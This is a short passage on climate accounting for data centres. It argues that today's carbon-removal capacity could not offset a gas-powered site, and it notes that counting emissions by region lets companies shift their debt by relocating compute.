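For now, money alone would not be enough. Worldwide, newer removal methods offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year, or at most 2.2 million tonnes of CO2. The gas-powered site alone would need four fifths of that (own arithmetic). A developer who takes the debt seriously would therefore have to run the site on clean power from the start, because removing the CO2 later depends on an industry that barely exists.

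Pelz and colleagues count emissions in the region where they occur, so a data centre in Southern Asia would use some of that region's credit even if most of its users lived in North America. A company could avoid adding to North America's debt by moving its computing to Southern Asia, without emitting any less. To prevent this, governments would have to assign the emissions to the users' countries.
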